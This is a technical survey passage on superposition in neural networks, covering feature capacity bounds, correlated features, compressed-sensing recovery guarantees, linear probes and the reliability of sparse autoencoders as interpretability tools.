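The features' dimensionalities cannot sum to more than d. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) calls a feature's dimensionality its *capacity*, and treats training as dividing a fixed total of d dimensions among features. Each feature gains capacity until the reduction in loss from adding more falls to a threshold shared by all features. Features for which this reduction is always above the threshold get a whole dimension, and those for which it is always below get none.

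Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give a short proof of the bound. Let F = WWᵀ, the *frame operator*, which is the sum of the outer products wᵢwᵢᵀ. It contains the same non-zero eigenvalues as the Gram matrix but does not change when we relabel the features. The sum over j of ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² equals wᵢᵀFwᵢ, so

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / (wᵢᵀFwᵢ)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ‖wᵢ‖⁴ is at most (wᵢᵀFwᵢ)(wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ). Each Dᵢ is therefore at most wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ, and these upper limits add up to the trace of F⁻¹F, which is d. (If W has rank below d, the same argument with a pseudoinverse gives the rank.)

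The sum reaches d only if the inequality holds with equality for every feature, which requires each wᵢ to be an eigenvector of F. Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are orthogonal, so the features split into orthogonal groups, and the directions in each group form a tight frame. If a group has n features of equal length in r dimensions, each has dimensionality r/n, which accounts for the fractions in the table.

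Ivanov and colleagues checked the premise in 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features, 16 to 512 dimensions and up to 99 per cent sparsity. The dimensionalities added up to almost exactly d throughout. In 16 dimensions this is weak evidence of special structure, since 1,024 random unit vectors would total about 15.8. In 512 dimensions random vectors would total only about 342, so a total near 512 does require an organised arrangement. But the theorem does not determine which of many possible shapes a tight frame takes, except for the triangle, tetrahedron and other simplices. The runs in which some features spread across several eigenspaces were also the sparsest, which are the most relevant to language models.

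### When sharing is worthwhile

Scherlis and colleagues solved a different small model in which a threshold for sharing can be calculated. Its task is to compute the sum of vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i and the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The network has only d units, each of which squares a weighted sum of the inputs. With the best bias, its expected loss is

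(κ−1) × the sum over i of (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 × the sum over i ≠ j of ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²

where κ is the features' kurtosis, here the average of xᵢ⁴. At κ = 3, both terms have the weight 2. The loss is then twice the squared distance between WᵀW and a diagonal matrix of the importances. The best approximation of rank d keeps the d largest importances and drops the rest, so no features need to share. Above 3, errors on the diagonal cost more than overlaps, and some overlap becomes worthwhile. A feature then receives a fraction of a dimension if its importance lies between 2λ/(κ−1) and λ, where the value of λ makes the capacities add up to d.

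For a feature that is active with probability p and, when active, uniformly distributed on an interval centred at zero, the kurtosis κ is 9/(5p). Sharing dimensions can therefore be optimal when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.01 the kurtosis is 180, and features share dimensions over an almost ninetyfold range of importance.

This model does not produce polygons. Some features may have whole dimensions to themselves, but all the features that share dimensions belong to one large group. Within a group, a feature's capacity must be proportional to its squared length. The optimum of the quadratic loss already has this property, but the ReLU network may do better with lengths that follow capacity less closely. Separate small groups allow that, but the capacities in each group must add up to a whole number. Sparsity encourages sharing in both models, but the small polytopes depend on the ReLU network's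 task and loss.

### Correlated features

Elhage and colleagues doubted that the polytopes would appear in real networks. They said the structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and thought it probably resulted partly from the toy model. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced parts of the work, which makes a programming error unlikely but doesn't show that real networks form polytopes. Another reason for doubt is that real features differ in frequency and importance, and many occur together.

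In small networks, Elhage and colleagues found that features that tend to be active together take orthogonal directions if there is room. If not, they lie side by side, and with even less room, the network stores only their sum. Mutually exclusive features tend to take opposite directions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the tables of cosines between class directions in ten separately trained networks. With six classes in two dimensions and uncorrelated inputs, the average correlation between two networks' tables was 0.18, so chance largely decides which features become neighbours in that case. The average rose to 0.47 for inputs correlated in pairs and to 0.92 under a global correlation pattern.

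Prieto and colleagues show that networks may not form polytopes at all when features are correlated. They trained networks on 12 features whose correlations follow a circle, like those of the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as PCA would. With six to ten dimensions it formed antipodal pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own dimension. Six is also the smallest number of dimensions in which 12 features can avoid positive overlaps, by Rankin's bound.

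The circle works because interference between correlated features can help reconstruct them. If two features always have the same value v, a network can store both along one dimension with weight 1/√2. Each reading gets v/2 from the feature itself and v/2 from the other, which add up to the correct value, v. More generally, when the data vary in at most d directions, a linear network can reconstruct all m features with weights whose squares sum to d. Storing each feature with length 1 and filtering out the interference requires a sum of about m. *Weight decay*, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the first solution.

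Prieto and colleagues trained networks on the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia text, excluding common function words. Networks with 200 dimensions grouped words by meaning. The groups were weaker at 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle. PCA on the raw word data gave the same circle, so it came from which words occur together in the text. These clusters and circles resemble structures found in language models more closely than pentagons do.

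Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that features can share a neuron even when a network has at least as many dimensions as features. Random initial weights can push several features towards the same neuron, and noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activations can keep them there. A polysemantic neuron may therefore be an accident of initialisation rather than the result of a trade-off between storage and interference.

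### Overlap and the loss of larger models

One prediction from overlap has a counterpart in language models. Shi and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues (2025) derived how a toy model's loss should fall with its width, d, when the model stores nearly all its features. The squared overlap of evenly spread directions averages about 1/d, so if interference causes most of the loss, the loss should also be proportional to 1/d. Simulations matched this prediction. It fails if the features' frequencies fall steeply enough: when the i-th most common feature's frequency is proportional to i^(−α), the loss instead falls roughly as d^(−2(α−1)).

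Liu and colleagues then fitted the loss of openly available language models of different widths and found that it fell as d^(−0.91 ± 0.04). They treated tokens as the features and measured overlaps in the model's final layer, which turns activations into predictions of the next token. Token frequencies had an α near 1, within the range where their toy model predicts an exponent of −1.

The match is close, though an exponent of 1 lies outside the stated error. It doesn't support polytopes, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/d. It also doesn't show that interference causes the loss, because the overlaps were measured only in the final layer, while the loss depends on the whole network, and another mechanism could produce a similar exponent. As Shi and colleagues suggest, a stronger test would be to check whether measured interference predicts how the loss changes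 when researchers vary the width or the feature frequencies.

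## When can the active features be read back from a compressed activation?

Suppose we know the matrix A in h = Az, whose columns are the layer's feature directions, and that at most k of the m features are active. Reading the features back means solving for z. The activation h gives d equations in m unknowns, so when m exceeds d, infinitely many vectors z satisfy them. Sparsity can still rule out all but one. *Compressed sensing*, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from fewer linear measurements than unknowns, shows when it does. The number of dimensions required depends heavily on the method used to compute z.

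### When two sets of features collide

Active features can't always be read back, even when their directions are spread out as far as possible. The three colour directions at 120 degrees are as spread out as three directions in a plane can be, yet equal amounts of all three sum to zero. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can then distinguish "all active" from "none active". A ReLU reader that recovers each feature perfectly when it is active alone outputs zero for all three when they are equally active, so its error grows with the features' strength.

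Every k-sparse vector has its own activation exactly when A sends no non-zero 2k-sparse vector to zero, or equivalently, when every 2k feature directions are linearly independent. If two different k-sparse vectors z and z′ give the same activation, then A(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. Conversely, if A sends some non-zero 2k-sparse vector to zero, we can write that vector as the difference of two k-sparse vectors, which then give the same activation.

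Any two of the colour directions are independent, so a single active colour can always be identified. With two active colours the condition fails, because red plus green equals minus blue. This collision is impossible if feature values cannot be negative, which is why mixtures of two colours could be read back in the earlier example.

The condition requires at least 2k dimensions. With random directions, 2k+1 are enough for any m, as Donoho and Tanner (2005) note in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*. For k = 50 that is 101 dimensions, even with a million features. But finding the active features would generally mean trying sets of directions one by one, and there are about 10²³⁵ ways to choose 50 features from a million. The condition also doesn't account for noise. Two very different sparse vectors may have nearly identical activations,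 so a small error in h could change the answer entirely.

### Basis pursuit and the coherence guarantee

*Basis pursuit* replaces the search with an easier problem. It finds the vector z′ that satisfies Az′ = h and has the smallest ‖z′‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The problem is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

If only red is active, with value 1, the candidates are (1+t, t, t) for every number t. The sum of absolute values, |1+t| + 2|t|, is smallest at t = 0, so basis pursuit returns the correct answer. If red and green are both active with value 1, the candidates are (1+t, 1+t, t). The correct candidate, at t = 0, has a sum of 2, but t = −1 gives (0, 0, −1), which has a sum of 1, so basis pursuit wrongly returns blue with value −1.

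In general, every other candidate has the form z + v, where Av = 0. Let S be the set of active features. Adding v lowers the sum by at most the total of |vᵢ| over S and raises it by the total outside S. Basis pursuit therefore recovers every z supported on S if, for each non-zero v with Av = 0, the entries in S make up less than half of ‖v‖₁.

A low coherence μ guarantees this. Taking the inner product of Av = 0 with aᵢ shows that vᵢ equals minus the sum of vⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ over all other j, so |vᵢ| is at most μ(‖v‖₁ − |vᵢ|). No entry can make up more than μ/(1+μ) of the total, and any k entries make up less than half of it when

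k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

For the standard and Hadamard bases in 4,096 dimensions, μ is 1/64 and the guarantee covers up to 32 active features. The collision described earlier for those bases involves 64, so the guarantee is within a factor of two of the true limit. For random directions, the guarantee greatly understates how many active features can be recovered. A million random directions in 4,096 dimensions can have a coherence of about 0.116, which guarantees recovery of only four. When m is much larger than d, the Welch bound keeps μ close to 1/√d or above, so coherence alone can never guarantee recovery of much more than √d/2 active features, however the directions are arranged.

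### The restricted isometry property

The coherence argument treats all overlaps as if they pushed in the same direction. A stronger condition looks at whole sparse vectors, in which overlaps of opposite sign can cancel. The *restricted isometry constant* δₛ is the smallest number for which

(1−δₛ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Av‖² ≤ (1+δₛ)‖v‖²

holds for every s-sparse v. If δ₂ₖ is below 1, no 2k-sparse vector maps to zero, so there are no collisions. A smaller constant also keeps the activations of different sparse vectors well apart. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, quotes a threshold from Emmanuel Candès: if δ₂ₖ is below √2 − 1, about 0.414, basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse vector, and noise in the activation causes only a proportionate error in the result.

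Random matrices have this property once d reaches a constant times k log(m/k). A random matrix nearly preserves the length of any one vector, with a probability of failure that shrinks exponentially in d. The vectors supported on a fixed set of 2k features form a 2k-dimensional space, and the matrix nearly preserves all their lengths if it does so for a fine enough grid of C²ᵏ unit vectors, for some constant C. There are at most (em/2k)²ᵏ such sets of features, so the logarithm of the total number of grid vectors is proportional to k log(m/k). By the union bound, a random matrix nearly preserves the lengths of all the grid vectors with high probability when d is a large enough multiple of k log(m/k). Vompa also cites a matching lower bound, so recovery that tolerates noise needs at least roughly this many dimensions.

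Computing δ₂ₖ for a given matrix is NP-hard, however, so researchers cannot simply check whether a trained model's feature directions have the property.

### Recovery as the survival of faces

Basis pursuit also has a geometric description, which gives sharper numbers. The vectors with ‖z‖₁ ≤ 1 form a *cross-polytope*, the m-dimensional version of an octahedron. Its 2m corners are the vectors with a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Each choice of k active features and their signs corresponds to a face with k corners. The matrix A projects the cross-polytope into d dimensions, sending its corners to the feature directions and their opposites. Some faces stay on the surface of the projected shape, and others fall inside it.

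If a face falls inside, some vector with a smaller sum of absolute values produces the same activation, and basis pursuit returns the wrong answer. *Living on the edge*, a 2013 paper on phase transitions in convex programs, gives Donoho's result that basis pursuit succeeds if and only if the face survives the projection. *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry* (Donoho and Tanner, 2009) explains that the proportion of sign patterns basis pursuit recovers is therefore the proportion of faces that survive.

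With the three colours, an octahedron with 6 corners and 12 edges projects to a regular hexagon. All 6 corners become corners of the hexagon, so basis pursuit recovers any single feature. Only 6 of the 12 edges become edges of the hexagon. The other 6 join two colours of the same sign, such as red and green, the pair on which basis pursuit failed above.

For large random matrices with normally distributed entries, the surviving proportion drops abruptly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 at a critical value of k/d. When d is half of m, Donoho and Tanner put this value at about 0.38. Recovering every pattern, rather than nearly every pattern, is possible up to about 0.089. If feature values cannot be negative, the two figures rise to 0.56 and 0.13. When m is much larger than d, the requirements are approximately

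d > 2k ln(m/d) for nearly all patterns

d > 2ek ln(m/(d√π)) for all patterns

With k = 50 and m = 10⁶, these give about 720 and 1,600 dimensions. The second figure is somewhat too low, because the formula converges slowly and underestimates the number of dimensions needed until it does.

Feature directions in a trained network are not independent random vectors, so it matters how much these thresholds depend on the kind of random matrix used. Donoho and Tanner solved nearly three million recovery problems using eight other kinds of matrix, including randomly chosen rows of Hadamard and Fourier matrices. The transitions fell in almost the same places, and the small differences shrank as the problems got larger. But none of the eight resembles the clusters and circles of related features that networks form on correlated data, so the thresholds are a baseline for comparison with a trained network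 rather than a prediction.

### Reading every feature with a fixed linear probe

Basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for every activation, whereas a neuron in the next layer computes a single weighted sum with fixed weights. Garg and colleagues therefore divide the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. *Linear representation* is the claim that h = Az. *Linear accessibility* is the further claim that each feature has a fixed probe bᵢ for which ⟨bᵢ, h⟩ is within ε of zᵢ. Elhage and colleagues had argued that linear representation implies linear accessibility, since a neuron in the next layer could select any linearly represented feature.

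Garg and colleagues show that the second claim needs many more dimensions to hold. If the probes must work for every k-sparse z with entries between −1 and 1, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is sufficient, and a number proportional to (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary, with constants that depend on ε. For compressed sensing, a number proportional to k log(m/k) is enough.

With k = 50, m = 10⁶ and every constant set to 1, the three expressions come to about 34,500, 6,300 and 500. The true constants could change these figures a lot. For instance, the simplest construction for the upper bound takes about 550,000 dimensions at ε = 1/2. The number of dimensions needed for linear reading grows almost as fast as k², while the number needed for basis pursuit grows in proportion to k. Both grow only logarithmically with m, so the number of features can still be exponential in the number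 of dimensions.

The upper bound follows from near-orthogonality. If each probe equals its feature direction, the interference is at most k times the coherence, so a coherence below ε/k keeps the interference below ε. By the coin-flip argument, m such directions exist when d is at least 4k² ln(m)/ε².

The lower bound must cover every choice of probes and directions. In the m-by-m table of inner products ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩, call an off-diagonal entry large if its absolute value exceeds ε/k. If some row i had 2k large entries, at least k of them would have the same sign. Setting k of the corresponding features to 1 and all others to 0 would then put the reading of feature i more than ε away from its true value, 0. So if the probes are accurate to within ε, each row has fewer than 2k large entries.

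Linear readout is impossible if d is too small. For any r = m/(4k+1) features, the block of the interference matrix formed by their rows and columns has diagonal entries near 1 and rank at most d. Alon's bound on the rank of near-identity matrices implies that, if d is below a constant times (k²/log k) log(m/k), every such block has a large off-diagonal entry, so any r features include two that interfere strongly.

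The features can be treated as points in a graph, with a line joining every two that interfere strongly. Any r points include at least two joined by a line, so by Turán's theorem the graph has at least m²/(2r) − m/2 lines. Each line accounts for at least one large entry. Averaged across the m rows, this means some row contains at least m/(2r) − 1/2 = 2k large entries, which contradicts the previous step. For k = 50 and m = 10⁶, r is about 4,975, and some probe would respond strongly to at least 100 other features.

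At these values of k and m, the theorem as stated covers only error tolerances ε above 0.79. This restriction matters little because a smaller tolerance can only require more dimensions.

### Probe directions and feature directions

Both the requirement and the lower bound involve only inner products between probes and features. Each probe must be nearly orthogonal to the *other* features' directions, but it doesn't have to point along its own feature. For example, if the common vectors added to the feature directions and probes in the earlier construction are three times as long as the original vectors, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, while each feature's cosine with its own probe is only about 0.1. But if the probes and feature vectors all have lengths close to 1 and the error is small, each probe must point nearly along its own feature.

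This is relevant to *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), networks trained to reconstruct activations from a small number of active units. Each unit has encoder weights, which detect it, and decoder weights, which it adds to the reconstruction. The two often differ, and people have disagreed about which gives the feature's "true" direction. Garg and colleagues conclude that there need not be a single one. The encoder weights correspond to a probe, which is needed to detect the feature, and the decoder weights correspond to a feature direction, which is needed to add the feature to an activation. A difference between them therefore doesn't indicate that the SAE has failed.

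Giving each probe a bias and an activation function does not avoid the lower bound. Suppose features take only the values 0 and 1, and σ is an increasing function such that σ(⟨wᵢ, h⟩ + βᵢ) is positive exactly when feature i is active. Then ⟨wᵢ, h⟩ must be larger on every input with the feature than on every input without it. A linear probe with a threshold would therefore work equally well, and Garg and colleagues prove that such probes also need at least a constant times (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions. They leave open how much a two-layer probe could help.

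### Typical inputs

The k² comes from the worst inputs, in which the active features all push one reading the same way. If the choice of active features has nothing to do with their directions, the errors have mixed signs and mostly cancel. The interference then has a typical size of √(k/d). Vompa proves a guarantee for this case. Fix the set of active features, and then draw the directions at random. Without noise, every one of the m readings is within ε of its true value with probability at least 1−η if

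d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/η)

For k = 50, m = 10⁶, ε = 1/2 and η = 0.01, this is about 7,600 dimensions. In most random arrangements of features in that many dimensions, we can read back most sets of active features, but not all. For example, activating the 50 features that overlap most with an inactive feature raises that feature's reading by about 2.4.

Squared error gives a less favourable picture of the same kind of probe. Shi and colleagues compare a *tied* readout, in which each probe equals its feature direction, with an *untied* one, in which the probes can be any vectors. They assume *isotropic* features, which are uncorrelated and have the same variance σ², and take their mean to be zero. If the directions form a tight frame of unit vectors, the total squared errors are

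σ²m(m−d)/d for the tied readout

σ²(m−d) for the best untied readout

The error is smaller for untied probes than for tied ones by a factor of m/d, which is 32 for 131,072 features in 4,096 dimensions. In a tight frame, the best untied probe is (d/m)aᵢ, the feature direction scaled down by that same factor, so the gain comes entirely from shrinking the readings towards zero. Even these probes explain only 1/32 of the features' variance, about 3 per cent.

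The two results are compatible because a rare feature has a tiny variance. In the example with 7,600 dimensions, a feature that takes the value 1 on 50 inputs in a million has a standard deviation of 0.007, far below the interference, which is typically about 0.08. A threshold of 0.5 still separates active from inactive features almost without error. A bias and a ReLU are therefore very useful on typical inputs, although they hardly help in the worst case.

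For 4,096 dimensions and a million features, the guarantees allow the following numbers of active features while keeping the linear probes' errors below 1/2 and basis pursuit exact.

| Reader | Sets of active features covered | Largest k |
|---|---|---|
| fixed linear probes, coin-flip directions | all | 4 |
| fixed linear probes, random directions | one fixed in advance, with 99% probability | 26 |
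| basis pursuit, random directions | all | about 150 |
| basis pursuit, random directions | nearly all | about 370 |

The first two rows come from sufficient conditions, so linear probes may manage more. The last two use Donoho and Tanner's approximate formulas.

Real activations probably fit neither the worst case nor the random one. Text does not produce every combination of features, so a guarantee for all sets is stronger than necessary. But training can give related features overlapping directions, so the active set is not independent of the geometry. This overlap can help, as when "December" supports the reading of "Christmas". Vompa's counterexample is "Christmas in July", which a model must read without the usual support.

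The value of k for real activations has also not been established. The number of active units in an SAE does not measure it when researchers choose that number themselves, as when Vompa set it to 32 for experiments on the language model Qwen3-4B and the image model CLIP. If k were around 20 in a layer of 4,096 dimensions, fixed probes could plausibly read a million features. If it were several hundred, the known guarantees would cover only non-linear readers.

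Vompa's experiments offer a little indirect evidence. They compare a standard SAE encoder, which reads all features in one step, with matching pursuit, which picks one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next. When reconstructions replaced Qwen3-4B's own activations, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.100 with the one-step encoder, 0.041 with matching pursuit, and 0.132 with a different iterative method run for 16 steps. Each SAE learned its own feature directions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reading method. Vompa calls the connection between these guarantees and how language models work speculative, but cites a proof that transformers can carry out iterative sparse decoding. Several layers together might therefore use features that no single probe can read.

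## Can feature directions be learned from activations alone?

Compressed sensing takes the matrix A of feature directions as known. In a trained language model, nobody knows A, so researchers must estimate both the directions and the feature values from the activation vectors. Under strict conditions, the activations determine A. Sparse autoencoders, the usual method, only partly meet these conditions. Two autoencoders trained on the same data often learn different features.

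### Dictionary learning

*Dictionary learning* is the problem of finding directions and sparse coefficients that together reproduce a set of data vectors. For activation vectors h₁ to h_N, the usual method is to choose a matrix D of learned directions and a code zᵢ for each vector so as to minimise

the sum over i of ‖hᵢ − Dzᵢ‖² + λ‖zᵢ‖₁

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, credit this objective to Olshausen and Field, who used it in 1996 to learn a sparse code for natural images. λ sets how much reconstruction error to accept for a sparser code. Each column of D must have length 1, because otherwise doubling every column and halving every coefficient would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

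Finding the codes is a convex problem when D is fixed, and so is finding the best D (with columns of norm at most 1) when the codes are fixed, but finding both at once is not. *Alternating minimisation* therefore starts from a guess for D, solves for the codes, uses them to improve D, and repeats. The objective never rises if each step is solved exactly, but the process can end at a poor solution.

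K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006, updates one direction at a time:

1. Holding D fixed, find a sparse code for every data vector.
2. Pick one column of D and collect the data vectors whose codes use it.
3. Subtract from each of these vectors what the other columns contribute.
4. Find the single direction, with one coefficient per vector, that best fits what is left. The singular value decomposition gives this answer directly.
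5. Replace the column and its coefficients with the result, and go on to the next column.

For example, if the leftovers in step 3 are (3, 4) and (6, 8), the new column is (0.6, 0.8) and its coefficients are 5 and 10.

### When the data determine the dictionary

For some data sets, different dictionaries fit equally well. Suppose the data are the four points (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), D has two columns, and coefficients may be negative. If the columns are the first two points, the codes for the last two are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). If the columns are the last two points, the codes for the first two are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Both dictionaries reproduce the data exactly, using six non-zero coefficients whose absolute values add up to 4.8, so the objective has the same value for both. A dictionary with four columns would need only one active feature per point, so the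 answer also depends on how many directions we allow.

Classical theorems give conditions under which such ties cannot occur. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) traces the theorems to Aharon and colleagues and to Hillar and Sommer. Suppose, for example, that each input has two active features. All the inputs with features 1 and 2 active lie in one plane, and those with features 1 and 3 active lie in another. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of feature 1. If every four feature directions are linearly independent, planes that share no feature meet only at the origin. Someone who can identify the planes can therefore find every feature direction from their intersections.

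For k active features, the requirements are as follows.

- **Sparsity and geometry.** Every 2k feature directions must be linearly independent, as in compressed sensing. A coherence below 1/(2k−1) is enough to ensure this.
- **Variety.** The data must include at least k+1 vectors in general position for every possible set of k features, because any k vectors lie in some k-dimensional subspace and only a further one can confirm it.
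- **Known sizes.** The competing dictionary must have the same number of directions and the same limit on active features.

If these conditions hold, the dictionary is unique up to the order, sign and scale of its columns. But the variety condition can't be met for a language model, which has far too many possible sets of features for any data to cover. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives weaker conditions that can suffice. For every feature, there must be pairs of inputs whose active sets share only that feature, and the feature strengths must vary enough within each active set that occurs.

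### Sparse autoencoders and the amortisation gap

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the optimisation for each input with a fixed formula:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder, whose columns correspond to those of D. The entries of z are the SAE's *latents*. If σ is a ReLU, training minimises the reconstruction error plus λ‖z‖₁. In a TopK SAE, σ keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so training only has to minimise the reconstruction error.

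An SAE thus *amortises* the computation of finding codes by doing much of it during training. The resulting loss of accuracy, compared with the best sparse codes, is called the *amortisation gap*. O'Neill and colleagues prove that this gap cannot be zero when there are more features than dimensions, at least two features can be active at once, and the encoder must handle every sparse combination of features.

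The three colour directions at 120 degrees show why. If at most two colours are active and their strengths are not negative, each point in the plane has exactly one code. But no latent of the form ReLU(⟨w, h⟩ + b) can always give the amount of red. To be correct for mixtures of red and green, w must have inner product 1 with red and 0 with green, and b must be 0. Mixtures of red and blue also require w to have inner product 0 with blue. These three inner products add up to 1, but they would have to add up to 0 because the three directions do.

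The theorem rules out only perfect codes. The bounds of Garg and colleagues imply that fixed probes can come within a small error of perfect codes if the layer has enough dimensions, so the size of the gap in a real model has to be measured. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that the gap depends on training, since an encoder may produce worse codes than the best its formula allows.

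To narrow the gap, Nelson and colleagues make three changes to a TopK SAE. First, they let latents be negative and keep the k entries with the largest absolute values (*AbsTopK*). Second, they add a penalty on the squared overlaps between directions that are likely to be active together. This gives a restricted isometry condition that must hold only for the combinations seen in the data. They call the result an identifiable SAE, or iSAE. Finally, they replace the single encoding step with five. Each step feeds the previous code back through a learned matrix, which can correct for interference in the first encoding.

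They prove that, given sufficiently varied data, two SAEs that satisfy this condition and have low reconstruction error have nearly the same directions and codes. To test the method, they trained several copies of each model with different random seeds. The synthetic data came from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, and the real activations came from the language model Pythia-160M. "Directions" in the table is the average cosine between matched columns of two copies. "Active sets" is the number of latents active in both copies divided by the number active in either.

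| Model | Synthetic: error | Directions | Active sets | Pythia: error | Directions | Active sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| iSAE, five steps | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On synthetic data the five-step encoder solves the problem almost perfectly. On Pythia it gives the lowest error, but its copies agree less than those of the plain TopK SAE. The same reversal occurs on the image model DINOv2. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of optimising the larger encoder. Another possible explanation is that real activations, unlike the synthetic data, are not exact sparse sums of fixed directions. The synthetic coefficients were also negative half the time, which favours AbsTopK over TopK, and real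 features may not give it the same advantage.

The AbsTopK row also shows that directions can agree even when the codes differ. Nelson and colleagues prove this in general by constructing a dictionary for which two equally accurate encoders activate different latents on the same inputs.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Even without an amortisation gap, the best dictionary for a given objective may not contain the features that a person would list. In *feature splitting*, a wider SAE replaces a broad latent with several narrower ones. For instance, it may replace a latent for base64 text with separate latents for digits and letters in base64. In *feature absorption*, a broad latent fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover because a narrower latent activates instead. For instance, a latent for words starting with S may not activate on "short" if there is also a latent for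 that word.

Suppose "dog" has the direction (1, 0) and "labrador" adds (0, 1), so an ordinary dog gives the activation (1, 0) and a labrador gives (1, 1). A dictionary with these two directions as its columns represents the labrador with two coefficients of 1, for an L1 penalty of 2λ. If the second column is (1, 1)/√2 instead, a single coefficient of √2 is enough, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the one with the lower penalty has a "dog" latent that doesn't activate on labradors. This is called absorption.

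Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a condition that covers this case in general. Let θ be the angle between two learned directions, and let z₁ and z₂ be the values of their latents, each zero on some inputs and never negative. At an optimum of the L1 objective, −cos θ must lie within the range that

(z₂ − mean of z₂) / (mean of z₂)

covers on the inputs where z₁ is zero. If z₂ varies widely while the first latent is off, the range includes everything from −1 to 1 and any angle is allowed. But if z₁ is "dog" and z₂ is "labrador", z₂ is always zero when z₁ is, so the range contains only −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which would make the two directions identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both a broad latent and a narrower one that activates only alongside it. Splitting and absorption both satisfy the condition by turning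 the hierarchy into categories that exclude each other.

In an SAE trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, Dorrell found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. He did find violations when he applied the same SAE to French or German text or to code. This suggests that real SAEs satisfy the condition on their training data, although it is only a necessary condition.

Dorrell also shows that splitting has no natural stopping point under the L1 objective. If several latents together reconstruct a data vector, a single latent in the direction of the reconstruction can replace them with a smaller or equal penalty, because a vector is never longer than the combined lengths of the vectors that sum to it. Given enough latents, an optimal dictionary can have one for every direction in which data occur, measured from the decoder's bias. A "labrador" latent in a very wide SAE is therefore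 weak evidence that the network itself has a separate labrador feature.

Shi and colleagues report that Cui and colleagues (2025) derived closed-form optimal SAEs for certain models and found that they recover the true features only when the features are extremely sparse. According to Dorrell, the recovery result also requires that no two feature directions have a positive inner product. Rankin's bound allows at most 2d such directions in d dimensions, so the guarantee covers at most 2d features.

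Tang and colleagues (2026) show that the SAE objective is *piecewise biconvex*, a result Shi and colleagues also describe. As long as the set of active latents on each input does not change, the loss is convex in the encoder for a fixed decoder and convex in the decoder for a fixed encoder. It is not convex in both together, and it changes form whenever a latent switches on or off. Training can therefore stop at spurious solutions, including ones with absorbed features and ones with *dead* latents, which are off for every input. Small changes to a dead ReLU latent's weights do not affect the reconstruction, so training has no signal to revive it.

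### Evidence that SAE features are unstable

If training can end at many different solutions, the result should depend on the starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They then matched the latents in each pair one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

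Separate runs shared 42 per cent of their latents for SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M, and 30 per cent for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Across nine copies of the Pythia SAE, about 35 per cent of a copy's latents appeared in none of the others, and many of these could be described accurately. A single SAE therefore misses interpretable features that another run would find. Agreement fell with more latents and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, so some of the instability comes from the choice of method.

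Two SAEs can describe the same subspace with different axes, as the two dictionaries for the four points above do. A low count of shared latents then overstates their disagreement. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) finds this pattern in many SAEs. Individual unstable latents do not recur across SAEs, but they concentrate in low-dimensional subspaces that do. These latents contribute little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, and they respond mostly to rare surface forms.

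Even if different runs found the same features, those features could still be wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested correctness on synthetic data with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active at once. When all features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. When frequencies varied widely, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent, and nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

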